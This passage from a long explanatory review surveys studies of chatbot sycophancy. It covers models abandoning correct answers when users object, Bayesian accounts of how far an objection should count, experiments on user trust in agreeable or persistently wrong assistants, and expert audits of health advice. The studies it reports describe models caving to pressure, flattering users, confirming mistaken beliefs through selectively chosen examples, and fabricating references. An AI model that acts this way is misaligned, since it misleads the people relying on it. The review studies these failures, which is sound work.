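The MMLU rates may not carry over, though, because a model that gets more questions right may also abandon its right answers less often. In Lee's data, for example, Qwen3-4B started at 85.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. At the MMLU rates, it would have lost 5.6 points, but it gained 3.9 because it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones.

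Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that ran the logic puzzles, had already published an equivalent formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. When they asked each question a second time, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 49.6% of its errors on MMLU, a larger share than Qwen3-4B did, and abandoned 11.6% of its right answers. Its accuracy still fell from 84.3% to 82.3%, because it had started above its break-even accuracy of 81%.

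The wording of the request also affects the result. When the same team told Llama 3 8B to look for errors in its answers, its average correction rate over three tests rose from 29% to 49%, but its rate of abandoning right answers rose from 9% to 32%. On those averages, the break-even accuracy drops from 76% to 60%. A user who tells a chatbot to find its mistake may therefore do more harm than one who just asks again.

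### When an objection repairs almost nothing

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a much worse result. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions from memory and got 119 right. When the user objected without offering another answer, the model abandoned 71 of its correct answers and corrected only 12 of its 81 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%.

| Model and test | First answers right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers abandoned | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
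|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, short reply (Lee) | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | 59% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, long reply (Lee) | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 76% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science, long reply (Lee) | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | 93% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science, long reply (Lee) | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | 74% | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia from memory (Tran) | 59.5% | 15% | 60% | 20% | −29.5 |

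Part of the difference probably comes from the type of question. Lee's models were given four options that included the right answer, and could work towards it. Tran's models had to recall a name or a date, and a model that drops a wrong date can easily replace it with another wrong one. Reasoning also helps more with an exam problem than with a missing fact, and Tran asked for short answers without prompting the models to reason. The two experiments also used different models, so they cannot show how much each factor contributed.

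New content repaired errors in Tran's experiment. When the user objected and also stated the right answer, the model corrected 65 of its 81 errors. But it adopted wrong answers just as readily, abandoning 77 right answers when the user stated a wrong one without any accusation. Repeating the question several times repaired only two of the 81 errors, and starting a new chat repaired none.

For each question, Tran then gave four models a sentence retrieved from related documents. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors that had remained after the question was repeated. Sentences without the answer corrected at most 12%. On questions the models had answered correctly, they also reduced accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%, depending on the model. A council's chatbot could therefore do worse by retrieving the wrong page than by retrieving none.

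### Medical answers under four objections

Some models give up right answers more readily than wrong ones. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) put 1,000 biomedical questions to ten models, which had to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". One of the ten, o4-mini, also wrote four objections to each answer, starting with mild confusion and ending with open scepticism about AI. At some point in the conversation, GPT-5 moved away from 88.4% of its right answers but only 68.4% of its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

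The study counted any change of answer toward the 68.4%, even a change from one wrong answer to another, such as from "no" to "maybe" when the correct answer is "yes". The 68.4% is therefore not a correction rate, and these figures cannot go into the break-even formula.

The option to hedge may also explain some of the asymmetry. Kim and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to settle on "maybe" and stay there. If "maybe" is wrong more often than the other answers, models that start with it will often be wrong and rarely change their answer, even if being wrong does not itself make them less likely to change. The study does not break down its results in a way that would test this.

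The OpenAI and Gemini models kept their answers much more often on 897 case reports, which asked the models to give a diagnosis in their own words. GPT-5 kept 83.3% of its diagnoses through all four objections, compared with 17.4% of its answers to the biomedical questions. The Claude models did not improve. Sonnet 4.5 kept about 16% of both, and Haiku 4.5 kept 4.7% of its diagnoses and 14.3% of its answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that an open-ended reply lets a model qualify and defend its position. But the judge, also o4-mini, used a looser standard for diagnoses. It counted a change only if the new reply contradicted the old one, so a model could express new doubts about a diagnosis and still be counted as keeping it.

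The ranking of companies also warrants some caution, because Claude's replies were limited to 300 tokens and its extended reasoning was off, while the other models ran on their default settings. Lee's results suggest that limits like these can change how a model is judged.

### Overconfidence in an answer and overreaction to criticism

A model can stick too firmly to its first answer and also give too much weight to criticism. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separates the two tendencies. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and University College London, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then passed on advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. In half of the conditions, they hid the model's first answer from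 it. This is possible because a model can see its earlier answer only if that answer is in the text it receives.

Most of the results concern Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the model switched 85.0% of the time if it could not see that answer and 39.2% if it could. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, though it provided no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar bias in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical ones from a user.

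Criticism had too much influence. To measure this, Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the model is confident to degree p in one of two answers, and an adviser who is right with probability q picks the other, its confidence should become

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

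A model that is 80% confident and receives contrary advice from an adviser who is right 70% of the time should lower its confidence to 63% and keep its answer. When Gemma's own answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. A shift that large would lower the confidence of the model in this example to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence by almost exactly the right amount.

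An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question is no better than a coin flip. Yet when Gemma could not see its first answer, advice from such an adviser led it to change that answer more than half the time, unless Gemma's confidence was above about 77%.

In an ordinary chat the model can see its earlier answer, so both biases operate. In this experiment they partly cancelled out, leaving Gemma slightly overconfident on average after opposing advice, though that average doesn't guarantee good judgement on any particular question. The two biases help explain why the same chatbot can seem stubborn in one conversation and too easily swayed in the next. The advice was presented as coming from a model, not the user, so a tendency to please the user doesn't fully explain the overreaction.

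### How much an objection should count

Users rarely come with a stated accuracy. A rational adviser would have to estimate how much more likely this person is to object when the answer is wrong than when it is right. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

new odds that the answer is right = old odds × (chance of objecting if it is right ÷ chance of objecting if it is wrong)

Suppose the chatbot is 90% sure of an answer, which is odds of 9 to 1 that it is right. If Maria would object 90% of the time when it misstates her savings and 1% of the time when it states them correctly, her objection cuts the odds to 1 to 10, and the chatbot should change its answer. She is mostly guessing about the closing date. If she would object to a wrong date 30% of the time and to a right one 20% of the time, the chatbot should still be 86% sure after she objects.

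An objection is harder to weigh when the chatbot doesn't know the user's expertise. Suppose one user in five has the council's leaflet open and is as reliable about the date as Maria is about her savings, while the rest guess at the date as she does. Averaged over both groups, an objection should lower the chatbot's confidence from 90% to 78%. The chatbot should keep its date, admit some doubt and ask where the user saw the other one, since the reply would show which group the user belongs to. If it had started only 60% sure, the same objection would lower its confidence to 37%, and it should withdraw its date, though not necessarily adopt the user's.

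Repeating the objection should change very little. Someone who has just insisted on April will probably insist again whether or not April is right, so the second message contains almost no new evidence.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from sensible updating by comparing how far a model's stated probability moves when the user holds an opinion and when an unnamed third party holds the same one. The extra movement for the user is the measure of sycophancy. The paper also compares the model's final probability with what Bayes' rule implies from the model's own earlier estimates, a test that works even for moral questions with no agreed answer. The models did shift further for the user. Whether this made their reasoning worse depended on whether they already reacted too much or too little to evidence. If a model reacts too little, sycophancy can sometimes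 move it closer to the right probability.

Models do take account of how reliable a source appears. Shapira and colleagues found that models adopted a wrong answer more often when its source was described as more accurate. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. But a user's report of a lookup result swayed most models nearly as much as a result that came directly from the lookup tool. If Maria had typed "the council's website says the end of April" without pasting anything in, the chatbot would probably have given her hunch far more weight than it deserved.

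### What a user can infer from a changed answer

*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) notes that a user who sees only a changed answer cannot tell whether the model has understood something or is just going along. The odds that the new answer is right vary widely. When Qwen3-4B changed an MMLU answer after a long reply, the new answer was right at most 62% of the time, compared with at most 14% for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia. Both figures are upper limits because some changes replaced one wrong answer with another. A user who doesn't know which situation applies should treat both the old and new answers as unverified.

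An apology also doesn't reliably show whether a chatbot has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B began 80% of its long replies to MMLU questions with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. Kim and colleagues found similar phrases in the replies of every model they tested, whether or not the model tended to keep its answers. What the model wrote after the concession seemed to matter more. Gemini models tended to acknowledge the concern and then explain why the answer still held, whereas Claude models tended to build on the objection.

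How much a chatbot's agreement with a user's suggestion is worth depends on how often it would have accepted a wrong one. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical questions in *Stop Listening to Me!*. The model first rejected a wrong option by choosing "none of the above", and then the user suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. On questions based on the US medical licensing exam, GPT-5.2 accepted 93.1% of the right suggestions and 4.2% of the wrong ones. Qwen3 32B accepted 47.7% of the right suggestions and 49.2% of the wrong ones.

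Suppose a user's hunch has a 20% chance of being right. At those rates, the chance rises to 85% if GPT-5.2 accepts the hunch. If Qwen3 32B accepts it, the chance stays at about 20%, because that model accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often. On difficult cases from medical journals, where GPT-5.2 accepted 20.1% of wrong suggestions, its agreement would raise the chance only to 54%.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not show whether its answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. A high figure may mainly mean that the chatbot will stick to its answer.

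The best clue to whether a changed answer is an improvement is what was added to the conversation between the two answers. Maria had pasted in the council's paragraph before the chatbot changed its answer about part-time work, so she could check whether the paragraph supported the new answer. But she had added only her own guess before it changed the closing date, so when it confirmed 30 April, she had no more reason to believe that date than before she asked.

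## Experiments with users: how errors and agreement affect trust

Maria could judge the chatbot only by how its answers read and whether they changed. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much people can learn from the way an answer reads in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 US participants answers from three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o), usually with an explanation. Each person read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The team compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to an answer, which chatbots don't normally display.

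### What people learn from an explanation

People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their estimates were further from the truth than the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. They also found a discrimination gap, meaning that people were worse than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

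The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. The team deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to asking chatbots easier questions could reasonably have expected better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the team compared long explanations, short ones and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. On the same measure of discrimination, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may encourage overly convincing explanations, because people tend to prefer detailed ones. A council that tells its chatbot to explain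 every answer at length may therefore lead people to trust its answers more than they should.

Expressions of doubt were more useful. People lowered their estimates when an explanation began "I am not sure". When the team analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps were narrower. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

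A later experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), also found that people relied on an assistant's wrong answers, and that their ratings of its justifications did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Participants were right 67% of the time when the assistant was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. They asked more follow-up questions and felt less confident when it was right, possibly because the correct answers were counterintuitive.

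### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

People might still learn from experience which chatbots to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. In the first, 123 students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for one group of students, right half the time for another and always wrong for a third. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer.

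In the fifth conversation the model always argued against the student's own answer, which was right about half the time. It persuaded 95% of the students it had always advised correctly, 80% of those it had advised correctly half the time and 61% of those it had always misled. The students had clearly learned something from its mistakes, but most of those it had misled in all four earlier conversations still took its advice. The fifth question was one they had been unsure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

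The misled students knew that the assistant was unreliable. On seven-point scales, they rated it 5.6 for how often it was wrong and 2.5 for whether they would follow its advice in a real situation. Across all three groups, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversations to 76% after them, but accuracy had not improved (51% before and 47% after).

When the researchers stopped revealing the correct answers, the assistant's record no longer made it more or less persuasive. The paper's summary figures show how much this matters. With feedback, people relied on helpful assistants 67% of the time and on unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without it, the helpful assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%. (These rates are lower than those in the first experiment probably because some of the later experiments ended with a question on which people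 had felt sure.)

People's reliance on an assistant tended to start high and fall only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The researchers had also expected trust to grow as an assistant proved reliable, but it did not follow that pattern. People relied more on AI advisers than on human ones (83% versus 65% in the fourth experiment).

An ordinary chatbot is not instructed to persuade people of false answers, so its users should expect lower persuasion rates than these. The finding about feedback is more relevant to them, because they rarely get quick, clear corrections. If the council rejects Maria's form weeks later, she will learn that the date was wrong. But if the chatbot had wrongly told her not to apply because she did not qualify, she might never have discovered the mistake.

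### Agreement on questions of fact

The chatbots in those experiments changed users' minds, whereas a sycophantic chatbot agrees with what the user already thinks, which might please them or make them suspicious. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants first gave their own answer. Half then consulted standard ChatGPT, and half a version built to agree with them. Everyone had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

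Of the 50 participants given standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of the 50 given the sycophantic version. Self-reported trust rose in the first group and fell in the second.

Carro also showed half of each group the correct answers. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, self-reported trust fell significantly only in the half that saw them. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues, but each half had only about 25 people, so Carro could easily have missed a fall in the other half. Comments from that other half suggest some people became suspicious without seeing the answers. Sixteen people in that half followed the chatbot throughout, yet 15 of the 16 said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with them.

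The figure of 29 out of 50 may overstate how much people relied on the sycophantic version of the chatbot. When a chatbot repeats a user's own answer, the user can "follow" it just by keeping that answer. Carro counts this as trust as long as the user also put the question to the chatbot. This may explain why people appeared to keep following a chatbot they distrusted.

The sycophancy in the experiment was also highly exaggerated, as Carro acknowledges. She rejected the work of 70 of the original 170 participants, in some cases because the custom chatbot had malfunctioned and put accuracy first. Her results show that people can notice and dislike an assistant that agrees with everything, but not that they would notice a single unjustified concession.

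### Agreement on opinions and personal conflicts

Sun and Wang's experiment on driverless cars helps explain when people notice. As described earlier, a chatbot that moved towards the user's position gained trust if its tone was neutral and lost trust if it also paid compliments. The clearest effect was on how authentic the chatbot seemed. On a scale from 1 to 7, adapting to the user lowered its authenticity score from 4.03 to 3.55 when it paid compliments and raised it from 3.71 to 4.09 when it was neutral. The evidence about trust is less direct because Sun and Wang used a statistical analysis to link authenticity to trust.

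The differences are under half a point, but participants' comments support the explanation. One participant who had talked to the complimentary, adaptive version compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. Another, whose chatbot had agreed in a neutral tone, didn't think it was programmed to agree and wrote, "I think I was making good points". Its system prompt contained instructions to take the user's side and support it with arguments. Compliments seem to have made some people suspicious of agreement that others took as a sign that their reasoning was good.

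Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people trusted sycophantic advice more across three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable (instructions from a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

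Users of the approving version rated it 8% higher for capability and 9% higher for integrity than users of the disapproving version rated theirs. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. Their belief that they had been in the right was 25% stronger, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The main weakness is that no group used a neutral chatbot, so the difference in trust may partly reflect dislike of a chatbot that condemns its user rather than a liking for one that flatters. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral version would not have easily solved this, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Their result shows that people trust an approving chatbot more than a disapproving one, but not whether they trust it more than one that gives careful, balanced advice.

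People did not seem to see the approval as bias. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and in the preprint such comments were about equally common for both versions. Another experiment presented the same replies as coming from either a person or an AI system. People said they trusted the supposed AI less, but its replies affected their judgement of the conflict just as much. A user who claims to be wary of AI advice may still be influenced by it.

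### The accurate chatbot that people rated lower

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they want in AI. Naveed and Fain then tested whether the version of a chatbot that best resists pressure also gets the best ratings.

The researchers gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The objective persona was told to put accuracy above agreement, to stay respectful, and to keep its position when challenged unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The soft-sycophantic persona supported users and disagreed only very gently, while the hard-sycophantic one put agreement above accuracy. The baseline had no persona instructions, so it was the closest to the model's ordinary behaviour.

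Naveed and Fain tested the personas on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, without pressure from a user. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for an incorrect or alternative answer. They also measured how often each persona accepted the assumptions in a user's account of a situation without questioning them.

| Persona | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Accepted the user's assumptions |
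|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% |

The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a column are valid. Without pressure, the personas were almost equally accurate, which suggests that the instructions had not changed what the model knew. Under pressure, the objective persona scored 22 points higher than the baseline. An operator could apparently keep the model from giving in in many cases by changing the system prompt. But the test did not include users who were right to object, so it can't show whether the objective persona would also accept a valid correction.

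The ratings came from 200 people, who each talked with one persona about three policy proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective persona scored 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. After statistical adjustment, the objective persona was significantly below all three others on respect and satisfaction, but the only significant gap reported for trust was with the baseline.

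Making the chatbot more sycophantic than the baseline did not significantly raise its ratings. This may be because the baseline already agreed with users' stated views at least 71.7% of the time on three sets of opinion questions. A developer comparing the two by user satisfaction would have had no clear reason to choose the baseline over the hard-sycophantic persona, even though the baseline kept far more of its correct answers under pressure.

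However, the experiment does not show that people prefer wrong answers. Participants rated the personas after discussing matters of opinion, which had no correct answer. The objective persona may have scored lower because it disagreed, because of how it expressed disagreement, or both. Naveed and Fain did not vary the two separately, and they say that people might react differently if accuracy and ratings were measured in the same conversation.

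The objective persona may still have affected people, despite its lower ratings. People changed their opinion ratings about equally often with all four personas, in roughly 37% of discussions. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. The overall difference between personas fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Losing some confidence after hearing a good counter-argument can be a benefit, even if it makes the conversation less satisfying.

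In a second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails, one to a shop and one to a property manager, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. Users of the objective persona, which gave more critical feedback, added about 15 words on average, while users of the baseline added about 9. An automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, though the task was fairly easy.

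### More confidence without discovery

A chatbot can strengthen a mistaken belief without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain how in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a number game. A player sees the sequence 2-4-6 and tries to guess the rule. Many people guess "numbers that go up by two". In this experiment, the rule was that all three numbers must be even.

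Suppose a player thinks the two rules are equally likely, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. If the chatbot picked at random from sequences that obey the real rule, that sequence might be ten times as likely under "up by two" as under "all even". By Bayes' rule, the player's confidence in "up by two" should rise from 50% to 91%, and a second example of the same kind should raise it to 99%. But if the chatbot chose the examples because they fit the player's guess, it would have offered them under either rule, so they are no evidence for one rule over the other and confidence should stay at 50%.

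Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. If each person shares a guess and gets back an example generated from that guess, the share of people who favour each hypothesis stays the same on average. Each person becomes surer of their own guess, but the group gets no closer to the truth. The proof assumes perfectly rational people who don't know how the chatbot picks its examples, so the effect doesn't depend on vanity or wishful thinking.

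They then had 557 people play three rounds of the game with GPT-5.1, which followed different instructions for different groups.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

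All the sequences in the last three groups obeyed the real rule, so even the confirming examples were true. The default chatbot was not told to agree, but it affected players much like the version told to confirm their guesses. With random examples, players found the rule five times as often and became much less confident. This drop in confidence was mostly appropriate, since seven in ten of them still had the wrong rule.

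In a fifth group, the chatbot praised the players' thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of the players found the rule. It therefore seems unlikely that praise held back the default group. A chatbot that sounds neutral could still mislead someone by choosing evidence that fits what they already believe.

The game is abstract and players had little at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real advice. But the same thing could easily happen with benefits. If Maria asked why people in work can't get the grant, a chatbot might list several real grants that exclude them. Each example would be true, but together they could convince her not to apply for the grant she qualifies for.

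### Why the studies disagree about sycophancy and trust

Each study compared a more agreeable chatbot with a different alternative, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

| Study | Subject | Alternative | Could users check? | Trust in the more agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro | Trivia | Standard ChatGPT | Half saw the answers | Lower |
| Sun and Wang, with compliments | Driverless cars | Balanced chatbot | No correct opinion | Lower |
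| Sun and Wang, neutral tone | Driverless cars | Balanced chatbot | No correct opinion | Higher |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Disapproving chatbot | No agreed answer | Higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy proposals | Objective persona | No correct opinion | Higher for the baseline |

Carro's participants wanted a fact they didn't have, so a chatbot that echoed their guess was plainly no help. The people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues wanted a judgement on their behaviour, and approval can pass for an honest judgement. This probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same chatbot factual and personal questions in a single experiment.

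The evidence that checking matters is stronger. When Jones and colleagues removed only the feedback from their procedure, people no longer relied more on the assistant with the better record. This result also helps explain why trust can stay high in personal matters, where nobody tells users whether the advice was right.

How agreement affects trust also depends on how visible it is. Sun and Wang varied only the chatbot's tone and its readiness to adapt, and the same adaptation seemed more authentic without compliments and less authentic with them. Carro's chatbot agreed so heavily that many participants recognised its behaviour as abnormal. In the number game, by contrast, players couldn't see that the chatbot had chosen examples to fit their guesses.

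Maria had no answer sheet and saw only one polite concession, which could easily pass for an honest correction. In those respects she was closer to the people whose trust rose. But her question about the closing date was factual, like Carro's, so she might have been expected to become suspicious when the chatbot gave way.

### Unearned trust and lost trust

Agreement can do harm by leading users to trust a chatbot more than they should. A user who feels the chatbot has confirmed her view may act on it and stop looking for other evidence. Errors can do a different kind of harm if a user who discovers them stops believing the chatbot's good answers too.

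*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found signs that people trust a chatbot too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right. In its experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to end up with the right answer if its first answer was wrong, but more trust helped if that answer was right. A general rise or fall in trust therefore can't solve both problems.

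Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user who can't tell which ones acts on 90 of them. On average, she acts on 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a bad experience leads her to act on only 50, she avoids 8 errors but ignores 32 more right answers. That may still be worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer would lose her a grant and ignoring a right one would only mean making a phone call. If she could recognise the errors, she could avoid them without ignoring so many right answers.

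Jones and colleagues found some evidence that distrust spreads in this way. In their first experiment, the assistant with a record of errors gave correct advice in the last conversation to about half of its users. It influenced people's confidence less than the assistant that had always been right, and the gap was larger when the advice was correct than when it was false. The statistical evidence is weak, and the other measure, whether people switched answers, showed no clear difference. But nothing in the results suggests that people withdrew their trust only from the bad advice.

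People who distrust one chatbot don't necessarily distrust them all. Most of Carro's participants who had used the sycophantic version said they would keep using language models. Of that group, 38% said they would do so under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT or without instructions to consider the user's beliefs. They could see that they were using a custom version and blame it for the problem. A council's customers might find it harder to separate a bad chatbot from the council, though Carro's experiment did not test that.

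It is also uncertain how trust affects people's checking of chatbot answers in everyday use. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that earlier studies of reliance usually asked people to accept or reject a single recommendation. Chatbot users often rephrase a question, refine a reply or combine parts of several replies. Someone may trust a chatbot and still check its answers out of habit, so a high trust rating alone doesn't prove overreliance.

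None of these experiments had users talk a chatbot out of a correct factual answer and then measured whether they trusted or relied on it more. Carro's participants answered before the chatbot did, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues the chatbot did the persuading. Naveed and Fain measured capitulation with simulated users and trust with real ones, on different topics.

Researchers could test this directly by letting people object to a chatbot's correct answer and randomly assigning the chatbot to keep the answer or give in. They would record what people did next, reveal the correct answer to half of them, and then give everyone a new question on which the chatbot was right. People's choices before the reveal would show whether they trust the chatbot more than they should when it gives in, and their responses to the new question would show whether learning that it wrongly gave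 in makes them reject good advice.

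## Studies of health, news and legal advice

Trivia and number games suit experiments, but people also ask chatbots about chest pain, elections and court cases. OpenAI reports that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Audits show how often experts find fault with answers on such subjects. To tell whether people are better off asking a chatbot, a study also has to compare it with what they would otherwise have used, such as a search engine, a professional or no advice at all. A chatbot that is wrong one time in five would be a bad replacement for a doctor but might still be better than an internet forum.

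### Health answers graded by experts

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit led by Nicholas Tiller and published in the journal *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

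These figures are rates of problematic answers, not error rates. The researchers called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, when followed without professional guidance. They scored completeness as well as accuracy, and they looked for false balance, which means treating unscientific claims as equal to scientific ones. A reply could therefore be rated problematic without containing a false sentence, for example if it presented a stem-cell clinic's advertising and clinical trial results as two equally good views.

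The researchers also chose fields prone to misinformation (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) and worded the questions to push the models towards bad advice. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, quotes several. Some are closed, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?", which has one answer that fits the evidence. Others are open-ended, such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?" That question implies that some supplements are worth taking, so a model that answers it as asked will recommend something. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers but only 51 of the 126 answers that raised no concern.

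Many people ask about supplements in just those words, so an adversarial question can be realistic. But the mix of questions was very different from what people usually ask, and the researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

The models were also old. Hedrih lists ChatGPT 3.5, from November 2022, and Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2, all from the second half of 2024. Developers had released much stronger models before the audit came out in April 2026, so its 50% figure is a poor estimate of what users would encounter now.

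The study also found two faults that better knowledge doesn't automatically fix. The chatbots declined to answer only two of the 250 questions and gave few caveats, so readers had little warning of which answers were bad. Their references were also poor, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which may look less impressive but spares users from searching for papers that don't exist.

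The same paper cites an evaluation by Draelos and colleagues of chatbots' answers to patients seeking medical advice. Depending on the chatbot, they rated between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of the answers problematic, and between 5% and 13% unsafe. The two teams used different models and graders, so the lower rates here don't establish that ordinary questions are safer. The unsafe share is the more useful number for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* describes a study of the same four chatbots in which failures included telling parents to give infants water and leaving out emergency precautions about miscarriage. A parent would have no obvious reason to doubt the advice about water and could not notice that the precautions were missing.

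Neither audit shows whether people would have got better advice elsewhere. The *BMJ Open* researchers did not grade a search engine's results or a doctor's replies to the same 50 questions, and web pages about stem cells might have scored just as badly.

### What gets lost between the user and the model

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford trial that compared chatbots with people's usual sources. In the trial, 1,298 people, chosen to resemble the UK adult population, worked through medical scenarios written by doctors. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, according to Reuters (2026). Each person had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Command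 R+ or Llama 3, and told the rest to use any other method. Most of the second group used a search engine.

The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports most of the figures in this table.

| | Named the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using a model | under 35% | about 44% |
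| People using other methods | over 40% | no worse than people using a model |

The models could identify the condition in nearly every case, but people who used them identified it less often than people who mostly used a search engine. Bean and colleagues found that information went missing at three points.

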